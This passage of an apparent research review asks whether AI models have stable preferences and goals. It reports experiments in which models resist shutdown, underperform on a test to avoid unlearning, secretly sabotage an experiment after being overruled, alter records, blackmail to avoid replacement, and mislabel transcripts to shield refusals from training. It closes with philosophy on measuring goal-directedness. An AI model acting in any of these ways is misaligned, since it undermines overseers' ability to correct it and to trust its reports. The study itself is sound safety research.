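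### Changing one's mind or doing a different job?

These shifts may be reasonable, because the prompts told the models to think within the task. A model writing a Reddit post may choose whatever suits the post or its readers, just as a speechwriter can pick different examples for different audiences without changing values. In Amin and colleagues' terms, the task-specific part of the reward has changed, while the part common to all tasks may be the same. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the context changes a model's preferences or its guess about what the user expects.

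People's choices depend on context as well. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) gave models a choice that included a premium option and varied the reason for buying. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium option when the reason suggested pleasure, such as a special treat, as when it suggested practical use. The same kinds of reasons push people in the same direction. Someone can spend more on a birthday dinner than on a weekday lunch without changing their priorities.

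This defence works best where the context bears on the choice. Writing a school essay seems to give a model little reason to rank AI self-modification as worse than a death, unless the model is guessing what such an essay would argue. Researchers could test this by separately asking the model which option the essay's readers would favour, then checking whether its answers account for the shift in its preferences. They could also tell the model that its choice will direct a real donation whatever the essay says. If the shift then disappeared, the model was probably writing for the essay's readers.

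Even if every shift is reasonable, someone who has only the neutral ranking cannot predict the model's choices in a new task. They would also need to know how the task affects those choices.

### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models rewards to test whether their rankings also influence their actions. They first fitted utility scales for seven models in four areas: religions, animals, countries and policies. The scales correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-out choices, so the models' choices were largely consistent.

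The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing which outcome went with which entry.

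Over 8,400 such pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, ignoring ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Zhou and Ackerman made other changes to the prompts to check that the judges could detect a difference in effort:

| Entry | Compared with | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
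| Written for a preferred outcome | Written for a less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Written after an appeal to do well | Written without the appeal | 76.8% |
| Written by a "world-class" writer or translator | Written by a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Written for a harmful cause | Written with no sponsor | 40.5% |

The appeal to do well reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to do better. Larger differences in utility did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

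Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences do not motivate models the way similar preferences would motivate an animal, and that preferences that look misaligned are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. But the harmful causes did lower the quality of the work. The researchers chose causes that models had probably learned in training to avoid, so at least some attitudes to outcomes affect effort. A model may also treat writing well as its job regardless of who benefits, as a conscientious translator might.

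The models may not have taken the stakes seriously either. A commenter on *Do LLMs have desires*, a forum post about the study, noted that it is hard to tell a model that lives depend on an essay while keeping the task realistic. The author agreed, because heavier hints would cue the model to behave as the researchers wanted, and suggested that others try different tasks.

### Preferences that do affect what a model does

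Other tasks have given different results. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five models rank 72 possible recipients of donations, then tested the models in separate conversations. The models' advice on where a user should donate followed their rankings almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is not very surprising, because "which should I donate to?" closely resembles "which do you prefer?". Stronger evidence that their preferences carry over is that all five models were more likely to refuse to give advice when the choice involved recipients they ranked low.

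Slama and colleagues also told the models that correct answers in a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. On complex tasks that required the models to act as agents, preferences had no detectable effect.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to send money to a recipient using a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. Models made more attempts for recipients they had said they liked when asked separately. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

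Preferences can affect choices that a model is supposed to make at random. When users asked GPT-5.5 to pick between two leisure activities by chance, how often it picked an activity correlated at 0.82 with how much it said it liked that activity. When the model could check a clock, the correlation fell only to 0.53, because the model often read the time before deciding which times would mean which activity. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. Betley and colleagues could not rule out that the ratings partly reflect what the model thinks would be good for the user. They also do not claim that models pursue the same values in every context.

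These experiments suggest that preferences affect separate decisions, such as what to recommend, whether to refuse and when to give up, more than they affect the quality of the work. The pattern is tentative because the studies used different models and outcomes. But it also fits the results of *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), in which models had to carry out the tasks they chose. The 20 models generally avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. On the study's scale, this feature alone lowered the odds of choosing a question by a factor of about six. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

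*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a direction in the activations of a Gemma model that tracks its preference between tasks. Adding this direction to the activations on the words describing one task, and subtracting it from those on the words describing the other, could move the probability that the model chose the first task from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. A natural next experiment would be to test whether the same edit changes how long a model persists or how well it writes.

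### From preferences to strategy

When other players are involved, an action depends on more than preferences. If a model contributes nothing to a shared fund, it may not care about the other player, it may expect that player to contribute nothing, or it may be thinking only one round ahead. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) therefore estimates preferences and decision-making habits together. The preferences cover the model's own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality and the environment. The habits include how heavily the model discounts later rounds and how often it repeats its last action. This method puts Armstrong and Mindermann's split between a reward and a planner into practice by making assumptions about which mistakes the planner can make.

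The researchers gave models 24 personas with different priorities and had them play three games about shared resources and collective risks. They also gave the models 15 standard economic tests of the same preferences. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict how the models played the games. But a behavioural model fitted to one game still helped predict how they played the others.

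So behaviour in one strategic setting can be informative about another even when direct tests are not. Part of this success may come from shared decision-making habits, because the fitted models include those as well as preferences. Abels and colleagues also specified each persona's priorities in the prompt, so any stability they found may come from the model following those instructions rather than from priorities it brings to every task.

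A model's choices are a more reliable guide than its own account of them. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software systems, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. They fitted a weight to each attribute from past choices. If safety had a weight of 0.8 and efficacy 1.2, for example, a drug two levels safer but one level less effective would score 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4 higher than its rival. The model should then choose it about 60 per cent of the time, mainly because of safety.

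The fitted weights correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of new choices. But when the models named the attribute that had mattered most, their answers matched the weights only 61 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the weights, particularly when two attributes matter almost equally. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so they weren't answering at random. To predict new choices of the same kind, an observer would still do better to fit weights to a model's past decisions than to ask for its reasons.

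## When a language model misbehaves in a test, does that show a general drive?

The preferences of Zhou and Ackerman's models had no visible effect on how well the models wrote. In some safety tests, however, language models have broken explicit instructions in ways that look like attempts to stay switched on. If a drive to survive is the cause, we should expect similar disobedience wherever a model's survival is at stake, whereas disobedience caused by some peculiarity of the test should stop when that peculiarity is removed.

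### Models that interfere with their own shutdown

The best-known test comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents. While solving a series of simple maths problems, a model learns that asking for the next one will shut down the computer it is running on. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports tests of thirteen models over more than 100,000 trials. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. Some models subverted it in up to 97 per cent of trials even when explicitly told not to interfere.

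The models differed greatly, and the wording and placement of the instructions affected the results. Models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it came from the developer than from the user, although OpenAI, for one, trains its models to give developers' instructions priority over users'. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that most of the results from twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when their actions would lead to a catastrophe.

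Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar experiment designed to find out why models resist. The researchers mainly studied Gemini 2.5 Pro, running it 1,000 times under each of five conditions.

| What the model knew | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown would come before it could submit its answers | 7% |
| The same, and that it should allow the shutdown | 84% |
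| The same, and that shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown would come only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

In these figures, a model counts as complying only if its next step is to ask for another problem, which is a stricter standard than Palisade's. In the first condition, Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save its work, which is hardly sabotage. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied fully in the last three conditions, in tests of 500 runs.

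In the second condition, Gemini did not immediately comply in 16 per cent of runs. In all of those runs, its written reasoning mentioned a need to finish the task or avoid losing its progress. In 89 per cent of them, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

The last condition works like the unlocked gate in the corridor, which tested whether an agent wanted the key for its own sake. Staying on helped Gemini with its task only until it submitted its answers, and after that Gemini let the computer shut down. A model that valued its survival as an end would have had as much reason to resist after submitting as before.

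Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions were the simplest explanation, and that the results point more to a risk of accidents than to models with their own agenda. The researchers did not rule out a mild preference for survival, but they thought this environment was too noisy to measure one. A model that completes 500 runs without a failure could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, even in exactly the same situation.

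Palisade's researchers replied that they had never attributed the behaviour to a survival drive, and agreed that much of it comes from something like a drive to complete tasks. But they disputed that clear priorities always stop models from resisting shutdown, because nearly the same instruction had not eliminated resistance in every model they tried. In an earlier round of tests, OpenAI's codex-mini prevented shutdown 47 per cent of the time, even though it had been told to allow shutdown even if its task was unfinished.

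Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer instructions in its own environment and found them less effective than the instructions it had written itself. This result doesn't fit either explanation well. If the models were simply unsure which instruction took priority, either wording should have settled the matter, whereas a strong drive to survive should have led them to resist both.

The evidence on whether models act to survive is mixed. Palisade's researchers found that every model they tried resisted shutdown more often when told it would never run again. But threatening Gemini with replacement made no difference once its priorities were clear. Survival may influence models a little when their instructions leave their priorities unclear, or the models may have taken such a dramatic warning as a sign that they were in a story.

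### Does it matter where the goal comes from?

Staying switched on helps with almost any task. Researchers call this a convergent instrumental goal, because agents with very different aims all have reason to pursue it. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one reader argued that the experiment is interesting because of such goals. In this reader's view, the model recognised that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, but gave this less weight than an explicit instruction. The reader doubted that adding an instruction against each kind of misbehaviour would work for long, because capable models would find many other unwanted steps useful too.

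One of the researchers behind the reanalysis replied that a model may avoid shutdown because it would interrupt the task in its prompt, or because training has left it with a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The first explanation accounts for all the results, so the researcher no longer counted the experiment as evidence for the second, but accepted that the second could still be true. The reader answered that the distinction makes little difference to the risk, because a model that works out afresh in every session that staying on is useful will behave much like one with a permanent drive.

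The researcher thought this point mattered most because, if developers control the model's goal in each session, they can also set limits that override it. The model would then be a powerful and dangerous tool rather than a dangerous agent in its own right.

The safety this provides depends on whether the limits cover situations nobody foresaw. Another commenter asked whether a general instruction to obey the user's intent would have stopped the shutdown resistance, and guessed that it would not. The researcher agreed, because the model does not know what the user intends in such an odd situation. The instruction that worked named the conflict in advance, and developers can write such instructions only for conflicts they have thought of.

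The two sides may also be describing different parts of one agent. In Amin and colleagues' terms, the maths problems belong to the part of the reward that changes from task to task, but a tendency to finish whatever the prompt asks for could belong to the part that stays the same. That tendency would be a general goal, even without a wish to survive. It would also fit the behavioural selection model, since training often rewards finished tasks.

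A goal need not come from the prompt, either. One of the Google DeepMind researchers expected stronger resistance if the test were repeated with a goal instilled by training. A commenter pointed to an earlier Anthropic experiment in which most models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even though they had no assigned goal and their successor would have had the same aims. Anthropic suspected that the blackmail came from a mixture of self-preservation, poor reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up. Fortune (2026) reported a study in which models disabled shutdown to preserve other models, which a wish for their own survival would not explain.

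### Changing one feature at a time

Palisade Research says most research on model behaviour provides existence proofs, which show that a model can act in a certain way under certain conditions but reveal less about why. The 2026 paper *Model Incrimination* proposes a way to investigate the reasons, called model forensics. Investigators first read the model's written reasoning for possible motives, then change the environment in ways that should affect the behaviour if a particular motive is responsible. Unlike auditors of implanted behaviours, they have no known answer to check against, so they look for agreement between independent experiments.

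Aditya and Gerson applied the method to Kimi K2.5. The model had to improve an email seeking money from investors, and the company's files showed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance. The model raised this in the email in 65 per cent of runs. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the rate fell to zero. Removing only the ethically troubling content lowered the rate from 65 to 35 per cent, about three times the effect of any other single change. Removing several possible motives together lowered it to about 3 per cent.

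They also changed who would receive the email. The model disclosed the surveillance to a board in 88 per cent of runs, to a reporter in 29 per cent, to a regulator in 23 per cent and to landlords in 11 per cent. A model moved only by ethics should have told a regulator at least as often as a board, so Aditya and Gerson infer that the recipient's financial stake matters. But telling a company's own board about its main client is hardly a leak, and the model may have been responding to that difference. The researchers say the main difficulty with the method is that it is often unclear what a change to the environment has actually changed.

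The same difficulty affects a case that had looked like self-preservation. In a companion piece, Gerson and Aditya describe an arithmetic test with a rule that any model scoring above 50 per cent would not be deployed and would undergo unlearning, which is training that removes knowledge or skills. DeepSeek R1 could score nearly 100 per cent, but in about 60 per cent of runs it scored 50 per cent or less.

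R1's reasoning suggested that it had misunderstood what the user wanted. It often inferred that the user wanted a low score, because the test was meant to determine whether it could go into use and high scorers would not. After the researchers made changes to clarify what the user wanted, R1's rate of underperformance fell from 60.5 to 4.2 per cent, close to its rate of low scores when it had an incentive to do well. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6 per cent to zero.

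Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion about the user's intent fully explains the underperformance. But their changes removed the statement of the test's purpose, lengthened the documentation, and presented the rule about high scores as something models were not supposed to read. The longer documentation may have made the rule easier to overlook, and the new presentation may have suggested that the model should ignore it. A model that wanted to avoid unlearning might also have scored higher after these changes, because it gave the threat less attention.

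A cleaner test would keep the threat just as prominent and add only a statement that the user wants the model's best work. Researchers could also keep the misleading description but replace unlearning with a consequence that no model would have reason to avoid. If R1 still scored low, a wish to avoid unlearning could not be the reason.

Investigations of this kind sometimes suggest that misbehaviour reflects a real disposition. *Model Incrimination* concludes that Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because it is disposed to avoid effort. In one coding task, the model could either fix many existing errors or find a way round them. It took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding effort. The researchers also looked for signs that the model knew the user would disapprove, such as attempts to steer a reviewer away from the shortcut. They found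 none, but could not rule out that the model had failed to understand the test or suspected it was being tested.

### Twelve features in eleven environments

These investigations each examine a few scenarios in detail. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, made similar changes on a much larger scale for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They tested 23 models in 11 environments, each giving the model a chance to do something people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. The researchers call such actions unsanctioned rather than misaligned, because many could have innocent explanations.

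The study varied 12 features of the environments independently, over more than 600,000 runs. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. These were whether the model had a stated goal, whether its goals conflicted with people's, whether it was under threat, whether people would review its actions, whether misbehaving would achieve anything, and whether its reasoning was private. The six non-strategic features included the date, instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, and the amount of irrelevant material.

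To separate the effects, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, in which the odds of unsanctioned behaviour are

e^(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b sets the starting rate for a given model and environment, and each c is the contribution of one feature. Each feature multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by a fixed number. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of runs, which is odds of 1 to 19. A feature that multiplies the odds by 1.5 raises the rate to about 7 per cent. If a second feature doubles the odds, the two together multiply them by 3, and the rate rises to about 14 per cent.

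This form assumes that each feature has the same effect whatever the others are, which is not always true. Aditya and Gerson changed the country in the surveillance scenario from Myanmar to Sweden, and at first this made no difference. After they removed several other motives, the same change noticeably reduced disclosure.

Strategic features accounted for about half of what the regression could explain, and for between 30 and 70 per cent in most models. The exact split means little, since a different list of features would have changed it. The effects of individual features are more informative. In its summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, UK AISI estimates that a stated goal and a goal conflict each changed the rate by a factor of roughly 1.5. Where these features had a clear effect on a particular model in a particular environment, they increased unsanctioned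 behaviour 92 per cent of the time. Explicit instructions not to act against people's wishes also had a large effect.

The 92 per cent figure is evidence of a tendency that carries over between environments. It is weaker evidence that the models were pursuing particular results, because they misbehaved about as often when misbehaving would achieve nothing. Järviniemi and colleagues note that the models may not have noticed whether misbehaving would achieve anything, since this was less obvious in the environments than threats and conflicts were.

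The importance of strategic features did not clearly change as models became more capable. More capable models did seem more sensitive to goal conflicts, though individual models varied a great deal. The effect was especially large for recent Claude models in an environment where a user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase. When there was a goal conflict, these models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. This counted as unsanctioned behaviour, but it may have been a reasonable response to a tense situation.

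Järviniemi and colleagues also warn about how researchers develop such environments. Their own first versions typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so they revised the environments until some appeared. Suppose researchers write a scenario in which a model faces a threat, see no misbehaviour, and revise the details until some appears. They then remove the threat, and the misbehaviour becomes rarer. The drop might not be evidence of self-preservation, because they chose details that produced misbehaviour alongside the threat, and almost any change might have lowered the rate.

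To reduce this problem, the Institute's researchers tested their revisions on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. This makes the comparison between features fairer, but the environments are still not typical of ordinary use, because the researchers selected them for producing misbehaviour.

A low rate of misbehaviour can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose one model interferes with its shutdown much less often than others. It may care less about its own survival, or it may be less inclined to interfere with any procedure people have set up. The two explanations predict different behaviour when a threat does not look like a shutdown, such as a message recommending a rival system.

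Järviniemi and colleagues suggest comparing how often a model interferes when doing so can change the outcome and when it cannot. If the rates are 10 per cent and 2 per cent, for example, the outcome seems to matter to the model. If both are 10 per cent, either the model is indifferent to the outcome or it has not understood that interfering is sometimes useless.

UK AISI concludes in its summary that earlier cases of misbehaviour are partly a sign of genuine misalignment in those situations. The researchers are more cautious in the paper itself, where they say that their results provide no direct evidence on the deeper questions about misalignment and scheming. That caution seems right, because a goal conflict could lead a model to work against people, but it could also draw the model's attention to an opportunity it would otherwise have missed.

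### Labels that follow their consequences

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's research blog, reports newer failures. The researchers placed models from six developers in simulated workplaces and searched for harmful behaviour. Because they refined each scenario using only some of the models, they warn against using the results to rank models.

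In one scenario, a research agent objects to an experiment on another AI model, and its team overrules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and openly interfered in another eight. Kimi K2.6 secretly undermined it once. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs, although all of them sometimes interfered openly.

Of the models tested, Gemini also remarked most often that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it said so and in 4 of the other 8, but these are too few runs to show whether the suspicion affected its behaviour. In other cases, awareness of a test may hide a tendency to misbehave. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its rate of blackmail in an older scenario rose from zero to about 7 per cent.

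One model can also fail in opposite ways in the same scenario. When a company founder wanted to hide a suspicious payment from investors, GPT-5.5 altered the records in 13 of 20 runs. In some runs it refused to help, and in others it secretly warned the investors. Loyalty to the user and a wish to prevent fraud would each explain some of these runs, but neither explains them all.

In a scenario about a misreported safety result, no model leaked confidential information itself in more than 3 of 20 runs. In a related run, however, the company's leaders told Claude Opus 4.5 to drop the matter, and the model then steered a hesitant employee towards raising it outside the company.

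A simpler task gave more consistent results. Lynch and colleagues showed models transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether it had complied. The right answer was always "non-compliant". The researchers varied only what they said would happen to the labelled transcripts.

| Stated use of the transcripts | Wrong labels from Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong labels from Claude Opus 4.8 |
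|---|---|---|
| Those labelled non-compliant will train future models not to act this way | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Those labelled compliant will train future models not to act this way | 16.7% | 3.3% |

Both versions mention training, so a general suspicion of training cannot explain the difference. The models tended to give whichever label would protect the refusals. In some of their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the other model had refused, then justified giving the wrong label by citing its effect on future models.

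As in the shutdown experiments, clearer instructions reduced the misbehaviour. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels in the first condition to 6.7 per cent, though the model then often refused to give a label. Another version kept the original definition but gave the models an explicit option to decline. The Claude models mostly declined, but several still gave the wrong label in 4.4 to 26.7 per cent of cases. That rate fell to 3.3 per cent or less when the researchers reversed the consequences, so ambiguity about the task does not explain the whole effect.

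The same pattern appeared in a longer task, in which a model tested another model through a whole simulated conversation before labelling its behaviour. When an honest label would have counted against refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, and GPT-5.4 in none. When the consequences were reversed, none of the three models made this error.

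This is better evidence of a disposition than a single alarming transcript, because the labels changed with the consequences in two quite different tasks. It is less clear how general the disposition is. All the transcripts in the labelling task concerned mass surveillance or distress in AI systems, which Lynch and colleagues chose because Claude models often treat them as moral issues. In the first condition, the main models from other developers gave wrong labels in only 1.1 to 14.4 per cent of cases, but the researchers had not looked for issues that those models might be more likely to treat as moral.

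The Claude models may want to protect refusals in general, or they may object only to training future models to help with surveillance or cause distress. Transcripts in which a model refuses a harmless request for a trivial reason could help distinguish these possibilities, since only a model that wanted to protect refusals in general would have reason to mislabel those transcripts.

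## Is there always a fact about what an agent wants in general?

Asking whether the Claude models want to protect refusals in general, or only refusals on certain issues, assumes that one of these is true. Some philosophers think such questions do not always have an answer. One way to compare their accounts of wanting is to ask whether two agents that act alike in every environment they will ever meet can still want different things. For example, two agents might spend all their time in the original corridor, fetching a coin from cell 5. If the coin were moved to their left, one would turn left to get it and the other would not, but nobody ever moves it.

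### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we calculate its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and desire in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that if the intentional stance predicts a thing's behaviour reliably and in enough detail, the thing really has beliefs and desires, and that having them is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

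Dennett denies that a lectern wants to stay where it is. Attributing that desire to it would correctly predict that it stays, but adds no predictive power because we already knew it wouldn't move. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition, that a goal should unify behaviour that no single mechanism unifies. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to different signals, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. By this condition, we have more reason to say that an agent wants coins if it reaches them by running, climbing and unlocking gates than if it only ever presses "right".

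Dennett denies that this makes goals a matter of opinion. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, including each movement of a stockbroker's fingers while ordering 500 shares. But if they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it predicts behaviour is an objective fact.

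The Martian example depends on what would have happened if the broker had moved differently, so Dennett's patterns seem to include more than actual events. If so, the two corridor agents want different things, because "get the coin" would correctly predict only one agent's action if the coin were on its left. But if two agents would act alike in every possible environment, any goal predicts both equally well, so they don't differ in what they want. A researcher who accepts this should choose tests where rival goals predict different actions and check that a goal predicts behaviour better than a simple habit does.

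### When two interpretations work equally well

The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out from scratch what a speaker means. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, one conclusion is that there will always be rival interpretations and no objective way to choose between them. Davidson thought this harmless, and in a passage quoted in Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991), he compares rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Amin and Singh's change of units is harmless in the same way.

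Dennett thinks that rival interpretations of an agent can differ by more than a choice of units. Suppose Brown and Jones attribute slightly different beliefs and desires to a woman named Ella, and bet on what she will do. Both are usually right, and they treat their mistakes as noise. When their bets differ, sometimes Brown wins and sometimes Jones does, and neither can learn from the results how to improve. Dennett argues that both may then have found a real pattern, and that there need be no deeper fact about which set of desires is really Ella's.

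"Get the cheese" and "go to the corner" each predict the maze mouse's choices in some mazes and fail in others, so they might look like such a pair. But the distance between the cheese and the corner helped to predict when each would fail. Before concluding that there is no fact about what an agent wants, a researcher should therefore look for a feature of the environment that predicts which interpretation will match the agent's behaviour.

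In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) was more optimistic that there is a single right answer. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes and desires. His answer was that Karl has whatever beliefs and desires best fit our common-sense principles about people. Under the principle of charity, we attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given his evidence and training. The rationalisation principle requires that these beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. This second principle rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed Alice, who hates money but always acts against her own aims.

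The principle of charity is risky to apply to AI because it favours interpretations on which an agent shares our basic values, and safety tests are often meant to find out whether it does.

Lewis accepted that Karl's desires might be indeterminate if no interpretation fitted all the principles and several compromises did equally well. But if two interpretations both fitted perfectly, he wrote, "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this a credo and offered no proof.

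### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. The researcher picks a utility function, which scores outcomes much as a reward function does, and measures how well the hypothesis that the agent is pursuing it predicts the agent's actions. The hypothesis allows for any level of competence. At each level, the researcher models the agent as choosing as randomly as possible while still achieving a given average utility, which avoids building in other assumptions. For a single decision between n actions, the score is the average of

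log p(action) − log(1/n)

over the agent's actual choices, where p(action) is the probability that the model gives to the action the agent took. The researcher uses whichever level of competence makes this average largest. An agent that chooses completely at random scores zero.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model also gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random gives log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores about 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

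The score also depends on which situations the researcher includes. Suppose another mouse always goes to whatever is yellow. In most trials, yellow cheese is on one side and nothing is on the other, but in some, the cheese is white and a yellow ball is on the other side.

| Share of trials with white cheese | Score for "get cheese" | Score for "get yellow things" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 |
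| One in ten | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Half | 0 | 0.69 |
| All | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When half the trials use white cheese, a researcher who recorded only whether the mouse got cheese would think it was wandering aimlessly. The score in the last row is high again because, under this measure, reliably avoiding cheese is just as goal-directed as reliably getting it. MacDermott and colleagues note that researchers could give avoidance a negative score instead.

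The choice of variables can also make the score too high. If the candidate goals include taking particular actions for their own sake, every agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score. A reward function that rewards an agent for its habits has the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend treating the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that an agent with a low score may still have a goal.

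The range of candidate goals matters too. In one of their experiments, an agent moved through a grid towards a goal region, and the researchers made the region larger. The agent's score for the true reward fell, because a larger region is easier to reach by accident. But when they searched a wide class of utility functions, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so the narrower goal of reaching only those squares fitted its behaviour better than the goal it had been trained on.

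Two agents that act alike in the environments measured get the same score for every candidate goal, even if they would act differently elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals from those that merely fit the agent's behaviour, but they leave this to future work. Until then, anyone using the measure should report the variables, the candidate goals and the mix of situations, and check how much changing them affects the score.

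### Cheese, yellow things or cheese in the top right?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their main reasons is that we can describe a goal in more or less detail. If a mouse has only ever fetched yellow cheese from the top right of a maze, at least three descriptions of its goal fit:

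| What the mouse seeks | White cheese, top right | Yellow ball, top right | Yellow cheese, bottom left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Approaches | Ignores | Approaches |
| Yellow things | Ignores | Approaches | Approaches |
| Cheese in the top right | Approaches | Ignores | Ignores |

These three tests would distinguish the descriptions, but we can always add another condition to a description, such as "cheese in the top right of a small maze". Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what counts as wanting cheese. Does a mouse want cheese if it takes cheese only with olives, or if it wants cheese only tomorrow?

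Which row of the table fits a mouse is an empirical question. No set of tests can rule out every further condition, but that is true of any generalisation from limited observations, and it does not show that there is no fact to find. Whether to say that the olive-loving mouse "wants cheese" is instead a question about words, which a researcher can avoid by reporting what the mouse does with cheese, with olives and with both.

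Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a modelling framework fits a system. They are right that a score means little unless we know the choices behind it, but two researchers who use the same variables, candidate goals and situations should get the same score. Similarly, a car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but two people who measure it against the road should get the same answer. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take the intentional stance to mean that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. That goes further than Dennett, who thought the success of the stance was objective.

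Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples show practical limits. In a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so even a mouse that craves it scores zero, just as a fragile glass doesn't break if nothing strikes it. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows.

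Rajcic and Søgaard instead propose running AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and observing features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without first deciding what the systems want. A researcher taking this approach would ask only how the two agents that always act alike each behave in the simulations. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the objection that people may come to use AI systems in ways that today's simulations do not cover. Knowing an agent's general goal would be most useful in those situations.

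### Goals as causes inside the agent

A realist about goals holds that wanting something means being in an internal state that causes certain behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a strong version of this view, which Dennett calls "industrial-strength Realism". For Fodor, beliefs and desires are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain, written in a kind of inner language. Two agents could then act alike in every possible environment and still want different things. If one planned its route using a representation of the coin and the other looked up each move in an enormous table, only the first would want the coin.

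Lewis also thought of desires as internal states, but he didn't require an inner language. According to Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation*, Lewis identified these states by their typical causes and effects. Their contents are labels we use to keep track of these causal roles, much as we use numbers to keep track of temperatures. On this view, two agents that always act alike could still want different things if their internal states played different roles, but two physically identical agents of the same kind could not.

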